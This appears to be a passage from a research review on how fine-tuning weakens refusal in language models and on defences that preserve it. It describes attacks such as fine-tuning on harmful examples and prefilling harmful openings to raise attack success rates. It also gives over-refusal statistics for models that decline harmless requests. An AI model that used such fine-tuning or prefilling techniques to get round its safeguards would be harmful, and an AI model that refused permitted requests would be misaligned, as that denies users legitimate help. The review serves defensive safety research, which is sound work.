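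### How few examples bring refusal back

Guo and colleagues also retrained their models on refusals to repair them. In both Llama and Qwen, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. The ten-example repair took about ten weight updates (five passes in batches of eight), at a fifth of the learning rate that had damaged the models in full fine-tuning.

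In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that a single safety example fully restored refusal in five models, regardless of how many harmful examples the models had been fine-tuned on. They attribute this to the low-rank structure of the safety gradient. If the weight changes that restore refusal lie in only a few directions, one example can change the weights in much the same way as a hundred would.

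A single example of refusal can't teach a model which requests are harmful. If the repaired model refuses harmful requests in general and still answers harmless ones, it must already have been able to tell them apart. This is consistent with the frozen probe results. But pretrained models can largely make this distinction before any safety training, so a repair from one example doesn't show that anything safety training added has survived.

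The repaired models may also refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues did not report over-refusal after recovery, and the ASR doesn't measure it. They repeated the general tests, and most scores barely changed. The exceptions were the Align-10k models after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Their scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 66.5 to 55.8 for Llama and from 78.6 to 65.5 for Qwen. Good scores would not rule out over-refusal, because the standard versions of these tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model can't decline.

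The repair restored refusal after the heaviest fine-tuning, but not general knowledge. Llama's Align-256 copy scored 30.6 on MMLU before the repair and 32.7 after it. This difference in recovery is weak evidence that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge and only disconnected the refusals, because the repair used 50 examples of refusing and none of answering exam questions. Zheng and colleagues brought lost facts back by retraining on related questions, so 50 exam questions might restore a good part of the MMLU score, though this remains untested.

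### Supplying the first words

Refusal can also return without any training. Guo and colleagues made their fine-tuned Llama models begin each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and then let them continue, which sharply cut the attack success rate (ASR). They reason that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the models must still have had that knowledge.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already run the control necessary for this argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They supplied refusal openings to pretrained models without safety training and tested them on the same 330 harmful instructions.

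| Model | Opening supplied | ASR without it | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Align-256, after 100 Alpaca examples | "I'm sorry" or similar | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Align-10k, after 100 Alpaca examples | "I'm sorry" or similar | 59.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained only | "I apologize" | 68.6% | 14.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained only | "I apologize, but I cannot" | 68.6% | 2.1% |
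| Gemma 7B, pretrained only | "I apologize" | 85.4% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 7B, pretrained only | "I apologize, but I cannot" | 85.4% | 1.0% |

*The first two rows are from Guo and colleagues and the others from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who used a different judge model.*

The pretrained models became mostly safe too. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give instructions, and a model can learn that from ordinary text, so a drop in ASR after supplying an apology isn't evidence that safety training survived. Safety training had taught the model to decide whether to refuse. Supplying the apology takes that decision away from the model, and would presumably make it decline harmless requests as well.

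The two fine-tuned models received the same fine-tuning and the same kind of opening, but the one previously trained on about 10,000 refusals kept only 4% of its ASR, while the one trained on 256 kept 41%. The extra safety training evidently still affected how the model continued after an apology. This difference is better evidence that some safety training survives than either drop alone, although it comes from a single pair of models.

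### Why the first words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over its first few output tokens. On the 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. To see how far the influence of safety training extends, they took harmful answers $y$ and, at each position $k$, compared the aligned model's predictions for the next token with the pretrained model's:

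$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, an aligned model continues it much as a pretrained model would. Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR from near zero to 42.1%, and supplying 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%.

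They suggest that safety training takes the shortcut of raising the probability of a refusal's opening words. This is enough to make the whole answer safe because a pretrained model can already continue a refusal well. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that early tokens get stronger gradients during training because every later token depends on them, which leaves the later part of an answer undertrained. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that safety training leaves refusal dependent on a few predictions at the start of an answer.

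Fine-tuning quickly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found that losses and gradients were largest at these tokens, where the model's predictions also changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They then tested the cause by holding the opening in place. During fine-tuning, they multiplied the gradient for each training token $y_t$ by

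$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the token more probable than the aligned model did. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If the model has doubled a token's probability, the weight is 0.4 when $\beta_t$ is 2 and 0.97 when it is 0.1, so training on the opening slows down while the rest of the answer changes almost freely.

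Refusal largely survived fine-tuning with the constraint. After training on SamSum's dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and its summaries were nearly as good with the constraint as without. After training on harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. This is stronger causal evidence than the final-layer patch because the method did not guarantee the result. The model could have kept its opening words and lost its refusals in some other way. The experiment does not show where in the network the damage occurs, since every layer contributes to the first word.

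It also helps explain the quick repairs. If most of what safety training adds is a preference for certain opening words, benign fine-tuning can remove it in a few updates and training on ten refusals can restore it. This fits a routing failure and forgetting equally well, because a small, simple habit should be quick to lose and relearn.

### Relearning is a measure of forgetting

The argument that something relearned quickly was never forgotten is older than chat models. Psychologists call the time a learner saves on the second attempt "savings". *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) reports that relearning, which comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus's work, was psychology's first formal measure of forgetting, and that Hetherington and Seidenberg first applied it to catastrophic forgetting in 1989.

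Networks that forget in the ordinary way often show large savings, meaning that they relearn a task with much less training than it first took. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten visual tasks one after another and lost much of the first when it learned the second. It needed less retraining each time it returned to an old task, and by the last rounds it had almost stopped forgetting. Fast recovery can therefore follow real forgetting. It may count against erasure, but it can't show whether fine-tuning broke a refusal mechanism or caused an ordinary loss of access.

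Even the case against erasure needs a baseline. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have compared relearning with the learner's own earlier progress, with the learning of alternative associations and with models that never saw the material. For refusal, the last of these is the one that matters. If a fine-tuned model needs $n_{\text{ft}}$ safety examples to reach a given refusal rate and a comparable model without safety training needs $n_{\text{new}}$, then

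$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{ft}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

If the fine-tuned model needs ten examples to relearn refusal and a model without safety training needs 1,000, savings are 99%, and some effect of safety training clearly remains. If both need ten, savings are zero, and the quick repair shows only that refusal is easy to teach. Guo and colleagues did not test a model without safety training, but zero savings is quite possible, given that a two-word apology made pretrained models mostly safe.

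### The rehearsal priming effect

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* comes closest to making this comparison. It predicts a "rehearsal priming effect", in which a model that has lost an earlier behaviour relearns it faster. Its explanation is that two models can refuse equally often but differ in how they would refuse.

Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a safe answer. The model's predictions $\pi$ are then a mixture of two distributions, $\tilde\pi^+$ for answers that turn out safe and $\tilde\pi^-$ for answers that don't:

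$$\pi = S\,\tilde\pi^+ + (1-S)\,\tilde\pi^-$$

In the simplest case, where the answer is a single token and training on one token does not directly affect the scores of others, one step with learning rate $\eta$ on data with distribution $p$ changes $S$ by about

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\,(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)\cdot(p - \pi)$$

Suppose two models each refuse 20% of the time, and the safety data always refuse with "Sorry". The first model has never seen such data and splits its refusals evenly between "Sorry" (10%) and "No" (10%). The second was safety-trained, and later training reversed its refusal behaviour but left its preference for "Sorry" (19%) over "No" (1%). Both divide the remaining 80% evenly between two compliant openings. By the formula, $S$ rises by $0.128\,\eta$ in the first model and $0.187\,\eta$ in the second, so the second learns to refuse about 46% faster.

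The researchers started with pretrained models that had learned to follow instructions from Alpaca but had no separate safety training. They trained the models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe answers until the share of safe responses was within half a percentage point of its starting value. All the models then behaved almost the same, but when the researchers trained them on the safe answers again, those that had received more safety training earlier improved faster. The same pattern appeared in emergent misalignment and in models trained to write positive or negative film reviews.

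The matched models also differed in the probability they assigned to the original safe answers. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of these answers was −1.376 before any safety training. It was −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. After the 1,024-step run and reversal, tokens in the safe answers were on average about 40% more probable than at the start ($e^{0.335} \approx 1.40$), although the model gave safe answers no more often.

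These results are good evidence that earlier training leaves a trace that doesn't show up in the refusal rate. But the trace may be of writing style rather than safety. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the safe answers, so a model that retained only Qwen's style would also assign them higher probability and relearn them faster. Training another copy on Qwen's answers to harmless questions in the first stage would show how much of these effects comes from style.

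The effect isn't evidence for a special refusal mechanism either, because it appears for film reviews as well as for safety. The paper relates it to the theory of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training can leave parts of an old solution in place if the new task doesn't depend on them. In the two-weight example of forgetting, training on task B left $w_2$ at the value learned for task A.

The paper also doesn't settle how to interpret Guo and colleagues' ten examples. It states that realignment is faster than the first alignment, but its experiments mainly compare different amounts of earlier safety training, and it doesn't report how many examples a never-aligned model needs to reach a given refusal rate. The reversal also used unsafe answers, which directly train the model not to refuse, rather than benign data.

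The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could teach a pretrained model to follow instructions from data without refusals, then make two copies. They would give one copy safety training, followed by benign fine-tuning until it complied with harmful requests as often as the other. They could then train both copies on 1, 10, 50 and 250 refusals, mixed with enough harmless requests to keep over-refusal equal, and test them on new kinds of harmful request. They could also teach a harmless habit during the safety training, to check whether refusal returns faster than other behavior learned at the same time.

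## Defences that treat the loss as forgetting

If fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, methods that keep models from forgetting old tasks should also protect refusal. Researchers in continual learning, the study of how networks learn one task after another, have developed several such methods. Some limit how far the weights or outputs can change, and others keep a few examples of the old task.

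### How the methods work

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, works like a set of springs that hold each weight near its old value. The springs are stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. With refusal as the old task, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

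Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\theta^{\text{safe}}$ is the aligned model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight $i$. The penalty uses only the diagonal because the full matrix would be far too large to store, but this ignores interactions between weights.

In the earlier two-weight network, task A depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so $w_1$ can rise to 3 without affecting task A if $w_2$ falls to −1. A penalty based on the full matrix would allow this. A penalty based only on the diagonal treats the two changes separately and penalises both. If the loss is half the squared error and $\lambda$ is 1, $w_2$ stays at 1 and $w_1$ stops at 2. The network then fails at both tasks, outputting 3 instead of 2 on task A and 2 instead of 3 on task B.

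Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, protected the network's outputs instead of its weights. They recorded the old network's outputs on the new task's images and trained the new network to keep producing them. Alssum and colleagues adapted this method (LwF) to language models by matching the last hidden state $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{user data}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x)\|^2$$

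LwF needs no old data, but Li and Hoiem warn that it may work less well when the new inputs differ greatly from the old ones. A benign dataset contains no harmful requests, so training with LwF never tests how the model responds to them.

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, stored old examples and used them to check each update. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient of the loss on a batch of stored examples. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, the update would make the old task worse, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

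$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\; g_{\text{ref}}$$

In the two-weight network, task B's gradient starts at (−2, 0). Once $w_1$ has risen slightly, task A's gradient points along (1, 1), and the projection turns (−2, 0) into (−1, 1). Training moves against the gradient, so $w_1$ rises and $w_2$ falls by the same amount, toward the solution that EWC missed. The protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps and for the average of the stored examples. A-GEM also only blocks updates that would weaken refusal, and never trains the model to refuse.

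Supervised replay trains on the stored examples directly. For a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ of requests $x$ with suitable answers $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{B}}\,[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, stored the network's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities. Their method, dark experience replay (DER), trains the network to reproduce those scores $z$:

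$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's logits. Buzzega and colleagues collected logits throughout training, while the safety experiments collect them all before fine-tuning. A variant called DER++ adds the supervised term.

The two kinds of replay have different targets. Suppose the original model begins a refusal with probability 0.6 on some harmful request. Supervised replay on a refusal pushes that probability toward 1. Distillation matches the original model's logits, which pushes the probability back toward 0.6, so it preserves the original model's mistakes along with its refusals.

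### Tests on safety

Alssum and colleagues tested these methods on models they had safety-trained themselves. They took the pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B and trained them on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the models on GSM8K, SST2 (judging whether film reviews are positive) or Python coding. In the poisoned runs, 10% of the data were harmful requests with harmful answers. The methods that used stored examples had 250 examples for GSM8K and SST2 and 500 for coding.

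| Method on Llama 2 7B | GSM8K, benign | SST2, benign | Code, benign | GSM8K, poisoned | SST2, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
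| SafeInstr (supervised replay) | not reported | not reported | not reported | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

*ASR in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.*

DER protected safety most consistently and modestly reduced performance on the new task. After benign training on GSM8K, its accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% for plain fine-tuning. EWC protected safety least on GSM8K and also did badly on coding, solving 8.5% of problems while plain fine-tuning solved 20.7%.

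The GSM8K result is much worse than what Cao and colleagues found for developers' own chat models, most of which kept refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Alssum and colleagues used far lighter safety training than developers do, which may have made it easier to lose.

LwF's ASR is identical to one decimal place in the benign and poisoned runs on all three tasks. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of numbers may be wrong and should be checked. On GSM8K, LwF's ASR rises to 55.6% when harmful examples make up 20% of the data, while DER's rises only to 3.5%.

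The team tested the other two model families, Mistral and Gemma, only on GSM8K. DER lowered the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma. LwF lowered it to 12.5% on Mistral, but task accuracy also fell from 49.8% to 36.6%, so part of LwF's protection may come from the model learning less of the new task.

After poisoned training, Llama 2 also refused more harmless requests with DER (8.9% to 16.1%) than with LwF (1.4% to 3.0%) or plain fine-tuning (about 1%). These comparisons leave out the aligned model before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether DER added refusals or preserved existing ones.

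### Why success does not confirm forgetting

Alssum and colleagues' results show that treating the loss of safety as forgetting leads to useful defences. But replay would also work against a routing failure, where fine-tuning weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing, because regular training on refusals would keep repairing that link. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with ten examples and interpreted the damage as a routing failure.

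LwF is more informative because it uses no refusals. Its success on benign data suggests that limiting changes on ordinary prompts also limits the damage to refusal. Kim and colleagues' weight averaging gave a similar result, which is consistent with both explanations. Testing whether LwF or EWC also preserves a harmless habit, the control proposed earlier, would help distinguish between the two.

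EWC's weak results aren't evidence against the forgetting explanation. Buzzega and colleagues found that a version of EWC fell far behind replay on ordinary image tasks. They suggest that its estimates of which weights matter become unreliable as training continues.

EWC has not reliably preserved safety in other experiments either. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on four benign datasets in sequence. EWC lowered the average ASR on AdvBench from 36.7% to 17.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. On HarmBench, Llama did slightly worse with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%). *SafeAnchor* trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, legal and coding tasks in turn. A combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of social bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary LoRA and to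 52.1 with EWC.

Replay can also fail if the examples are poor. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five ordinary tasks and measured how often it gave harmful answers. The average was 6.3% without replay, 31.6% with examples from BeaverTails mixed in, and 0.6% with safety examples that the model had generated itself. A second model had checked the generated examples, and the researchers had replaced the unsafe answers. On OLMo 2, whose developers publish its original safety data, generated examples worked about as well as the originals (0.5% and 0.6% harmful answers).

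### Three harmless tasks in sequence

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared the loss of refusal with the loss of other recently learned tasks. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code completion, science questions and summaries of German news, with 5,000 examples of each. They tried all six possible orders of the three tasks and tested the models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

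Every task order raised the attack success rate (ASR). Fine-tuning raised the average from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral. The order mattered a great deal on Llama, where training on science questions first raised the rate only to 10.4%, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. Training in three stages on code alone also weakened refusal in both models, so the damage doesn't require a mixture of tasks.

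The models kept nearly everything they had learned from the earlier tasks. With plain fine-tuning, the average drop from a task's best score to its final score was at most 2.3 points, whereas Mistral's code score had risen from 9.8 to about 54. Refusal appears to be much more fragile than other skills that the same model learned recently.

However, these tasks are an imperfect control. All three stages of fine-tuning could damage refusal, while only the two later stages could damage the first task and only the last could damage the second. Much of the damage to refusal came in the first stage, before there was an earlier downstream task to forget. On Llama, the average ASR rose by about 17 points in that stage and by 10 in the next two combined. On Mistral, it rose by 12 points in the first stage and 4 in the next two. The later rises are still larger than the losses on the tasks, but by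 a much smaller margin than the total rises are.

The tasks also conflict with refusal more than with each other, because all three train the model to answer and none trains it to write worse summaries. Summary scores fall gradually, whereas refusal can fail abruptly, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The experiments also don't match the amount of practice, since the models learned to refuse during the developers' training and learned the other tasks during the experiments.

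In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and a general task in both orders to control for recency. They used similar amounts of data for most of the tasks. In all nine task pairs, the model lost more accuracy on the first task when it was the safety task than when it was the general task.

The gap between the general loss and the safety loss can be much smaller when each is measured as a share of the model's original margin above chance. In one pair of tasks, the general task was to answer yes-or-no questions and the safety task was to label statements as toxic or not. The model's score fell by 9.3 points, from 61.1%, on the general task and by 38.1 points, from 91.2%, on the safety task. Guessing scores about 50% on both, so the model lost about 84% of its margin on the general task and 92% on the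 safety task.

Other pairs still show a large gap. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 98.0% to 54.6% after training on science questions, whereas accuracy on science questions fell by only one point after training on BBQ. This may be because science questions always have a definite answer, so training on them teaches the model always to choose one. For many BBQ questions, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Ung and colleagues report that the model did much worse on these ambiguous questions than on the other BBQ questions. None of their safety tasks tested refusal of harmful requests, but refusal could weaken in the same way when every training example contains a helpful answer.

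A model that forgets more of its earlier tasks doesn't necessarily lose more of its safety training. In Bach and colleagues' experiments with plain fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B lost an average of 18.5 points on earlier tasks after later training, and its average attack success rate (ASR) was 16.6%. Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing on the earlier tasks, yet its average ASR was 44.2%. A single general tendency to forget would not predict this pattern, but the experiments covered only three models with different safety training, which is too few to rule it out.

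### Teaching refusal or copying the original model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also separated the two kinds of replay. During each task, they mixed in the same 500 WildJailbreak examples: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. They turned the supervised loss and the distillation loss on or off independently, which gave four versions of training.

| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
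|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
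| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

*Results from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado after all three tasks, averaged over three of the six orders.*

If a defence only prevented forgetting, Mistral should have ended near its original attack success rate of 52.1%. Distillation came close, at 46.7%. Supervised replay reached 1.0%, so it must have taught the model to refuse requests that it used to answer. Because this is additional safety training, its success is weak evidence of what fine-tuning had made the model forget.

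It also made Mistral refuse 66.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The mix of stored examples accounts for part of this. Raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% reduced over-refusal with both losses by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, but increased the ASR by 1 to 6 points.

A further control ruled out data batching as the main reason for these differences. It used the replay runs' batches and number of updates but switched off both replay losses. The average ASR was 71.2% on Mistral and 41.7% on Llama, close to plain fine-tuning. The contrast between supervised replay and distillation also appeared with different random seeds. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, supervised replay lowered the ASR from 2.1% to 1.2% and raised over-refusal from 79.0% to 91.6%, while distillation left the ASR unchanged and raised over-refusal to 82.4%.

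Plain fine-tuning also cut Llama's refusals of harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard from 72.4% to 11.1%, which suggests that it weakens refusal in general and not just refusal of harmful requests. If we assume that the model's preference for refusing follows a bell curve within each group of requests, and count every answer not judged harmful as a refusal, that preference shifted toward compliance by about 1.3 standard deviations for harmful requests and about 1.8 for harmless ones. A single broad shift toward answering could explain most of both changes, which fits Cao and colleagues' results at the template token.

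### Safety with a different refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the refusal direction after training, using 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts at one layer of each model. They compared it with the original direction, then removed it from the fine-tuned model's states to see how many refusals depended on it. If $R$ is the refusal rate on 60 other harmful requests and $R_{\text{removed}}$ is the rate after the removal, the share of refusals lost is

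$$1 - \frac{R_{\text{removed}}}{R}$$

| Training | Mistral, cosine to original | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, refusals lost | Llama, cosine to original | Llama, ASR | Llama, refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 52.1% | 42% | 1.000 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
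| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

*Results from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. A negative share means that refusals increased, but Mistral refused only 15% of these requests after plain fine-tuning, so a small change produces a large ratio.*

On Mistral, supervised replay turned the direction by about 44 degrees and distillation turned it by 13, yet supervised replay gave a far lower ASR. Plain fine-tuning turned it by 43 degrees, about as much as supervised replay, but left the model complying with 69.6% of harmful requests instead of 1.0%. The angle therefore can't be used to determine whether a model is safe.

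This weakens the case for defences that try to preserve safety by preserving the refusal direction. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri penalise changes within the refusal cone, and Du and colleagues penalise changes along a single direction. Both methods can still work, because a model that keeps its original direction may also keep its original behaviour, as both models nearly did under distillation. But this preserves only as much safety as the original model had. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests when its direction stayed almost fixed. Supervised replay made both models safer, even though the direction moved much further.

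Some of the rotation may come from the measurement problem described earlier, in which the estimated direction rotates when the model changes which prompts it refuses. The harmless group consisted of safe XSTest prompts, and the models refused about a quarter of them after supervised replay.

The removal test partly avoids this problem because it intervenes on the model. On Llama, removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model but only 6% after supervised replay. The new refusals hardly depended on the direction the researchers had found. They may depend on several directions, or on one that is easier to find at another layer, and a test at a single layer can't distinguish these possibilities.

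The wording of the replayed refusals could also matter. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked refusals that begin in the same few ways to a concentrated refusal direction in a small OLMo 2 model. Training with more varied openings made refusal harder to remove. If WildJailbreak's refusals vary more than Llama's own, this might explain why so many survived. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado could test this by repeating the replay with the same requests but the same opening for every refusal.

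## Defences that protect a located part of the model

If fine-tuning breaks a specific structure, protecting that structure should be enough to preserve refusal. Researchers have built defences on this idea that act on hidden states, weights, outputs or training data, and most of them lower the attack success rate (ASR). A lower ASR doesn't by itself show that a defence protects the right structure, because almost any limit on how far a model changes would also lower it.

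### Holding hidden states in place

RefusalGuard, the defence that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri propose, adds a penalty to ReFT, the method that edits hidden states. It penalises the part of each edit that lies along the aligned model's refusal directions. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \big\| B_\ell B_\ell^\top (\tilde h_\ell - h_\ell) \big\|^2$$

where $h_\ell$ and $\tilde h_\ell$ are the states just before and after the edit at layer $\ell$, and the columns of $B_\ell$ are the refusal directions there. If those directions are the first two coordinates and an edit changes the state by (1, 2, 5), the penalty is $1 + 4 = 5$, and the change of 5 in the third coordinate costs nothing.

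This protection can extend to harmful requests even when the customer's data contain none. Each layer's edits lie within a few learned directions, so once training turns those directions away from the refusal subspace, the edits do not directly affect refusal on any prompt. But the penalty applies to each edit separately, so it does not penalise a change at layer 8 that later layers carry into the refusal directions at layer 16.

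| Fine-tuning data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 69.0–75.0% | 0.9–2.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

*Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ASR ranges cover three sets of harmful requests. Accuracy is on the task in the first column, or on GSM8K for the harmful examples.*

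The table makes the penalty look more effective than it is, because the two methods also differ in what they train. ReFT without the penalty is a fairer control. In the harmful-training test that tracked the refusal cone, its ASR was 41%, compared with 12% with a moderate penalty and 7% with the strongest, so the penalty does help. For benign data, the only comparison is with LoRA, so editing hidden states might have preserved much of the refusal without any penalty.

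Du and colleagues improved their projection penalty by applying a strong version only at the start of training, when the refusal direction moves fastest. In Llama 3, where the light penalty had barely helped, this lowered the attack success rate after benign training from 71.3% to 37.9%. Adding 1,000 safety examples lowered it further, to 9.2%, with reasoning accuracy almost unchanged.

The safety examples may account for much of that last improvement. On Llama 2, the ASR was 35.3% with the examples alone, 20.5% with the early penalty alone, and 12.9% with the two together, so both contributed. Du and colleagues didn't test the examples alone on Llama 3, but another defence that used the same examples reached 11.0% on that model without constraining the refusal direction.

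### Correcting the weights

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the weights after fine-tuning. For each matrix, it takes the difference $V$ between the aligned model's weights and the pretrained model's, and uses it to filter the fine-tuning update $D$. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the filtered update is

$$D' = \frac{V V^\top}{\sigma_1^2}\, D$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $V$. If alignment changed a matrix with strength 2 in one direction and 1 in another, the filter keeps all of the update in the first direction and a quarter of it in the second. A threshold decides which matrices to filter.

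Filtering also shrinks the update, to between 8% and 17% of its original length at the strictest setting. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the filter with a control that shrank each update by the same amount without changing its direction. After one kind of training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 88% to 96% of harmful requests with the filter and 48% to 78% with the control. The direction of the filtered update therefore matters, but shrinking alone restored more than half of the refusals on average.

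With a smaller update, the model also learns less of the customer's task. In Du and colleagues' benign fine-tuning test on Llama 2, Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 61.2% to 42.6%, but reasoning accuracy fell from 66.0% to 57.2%.

Yang and colleagues designed AsFT to avoid this cost by constraining the weights during training. It minimises

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|^2$$

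where $C$ projects the weight change $\Delta W$ onto the alignment direction, which is again the difference between aligned and pretrained weights. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The share of harmful answers was 17.6% without a defence, 5.6% with Safe LoRA and 4.0% with AsFT. AsFT kept the undefended accuracy of 84.3%, while Safe LoRA's was 81.2%. On clean data, the undefended model gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time, so this test reveals little about damage from benign training.

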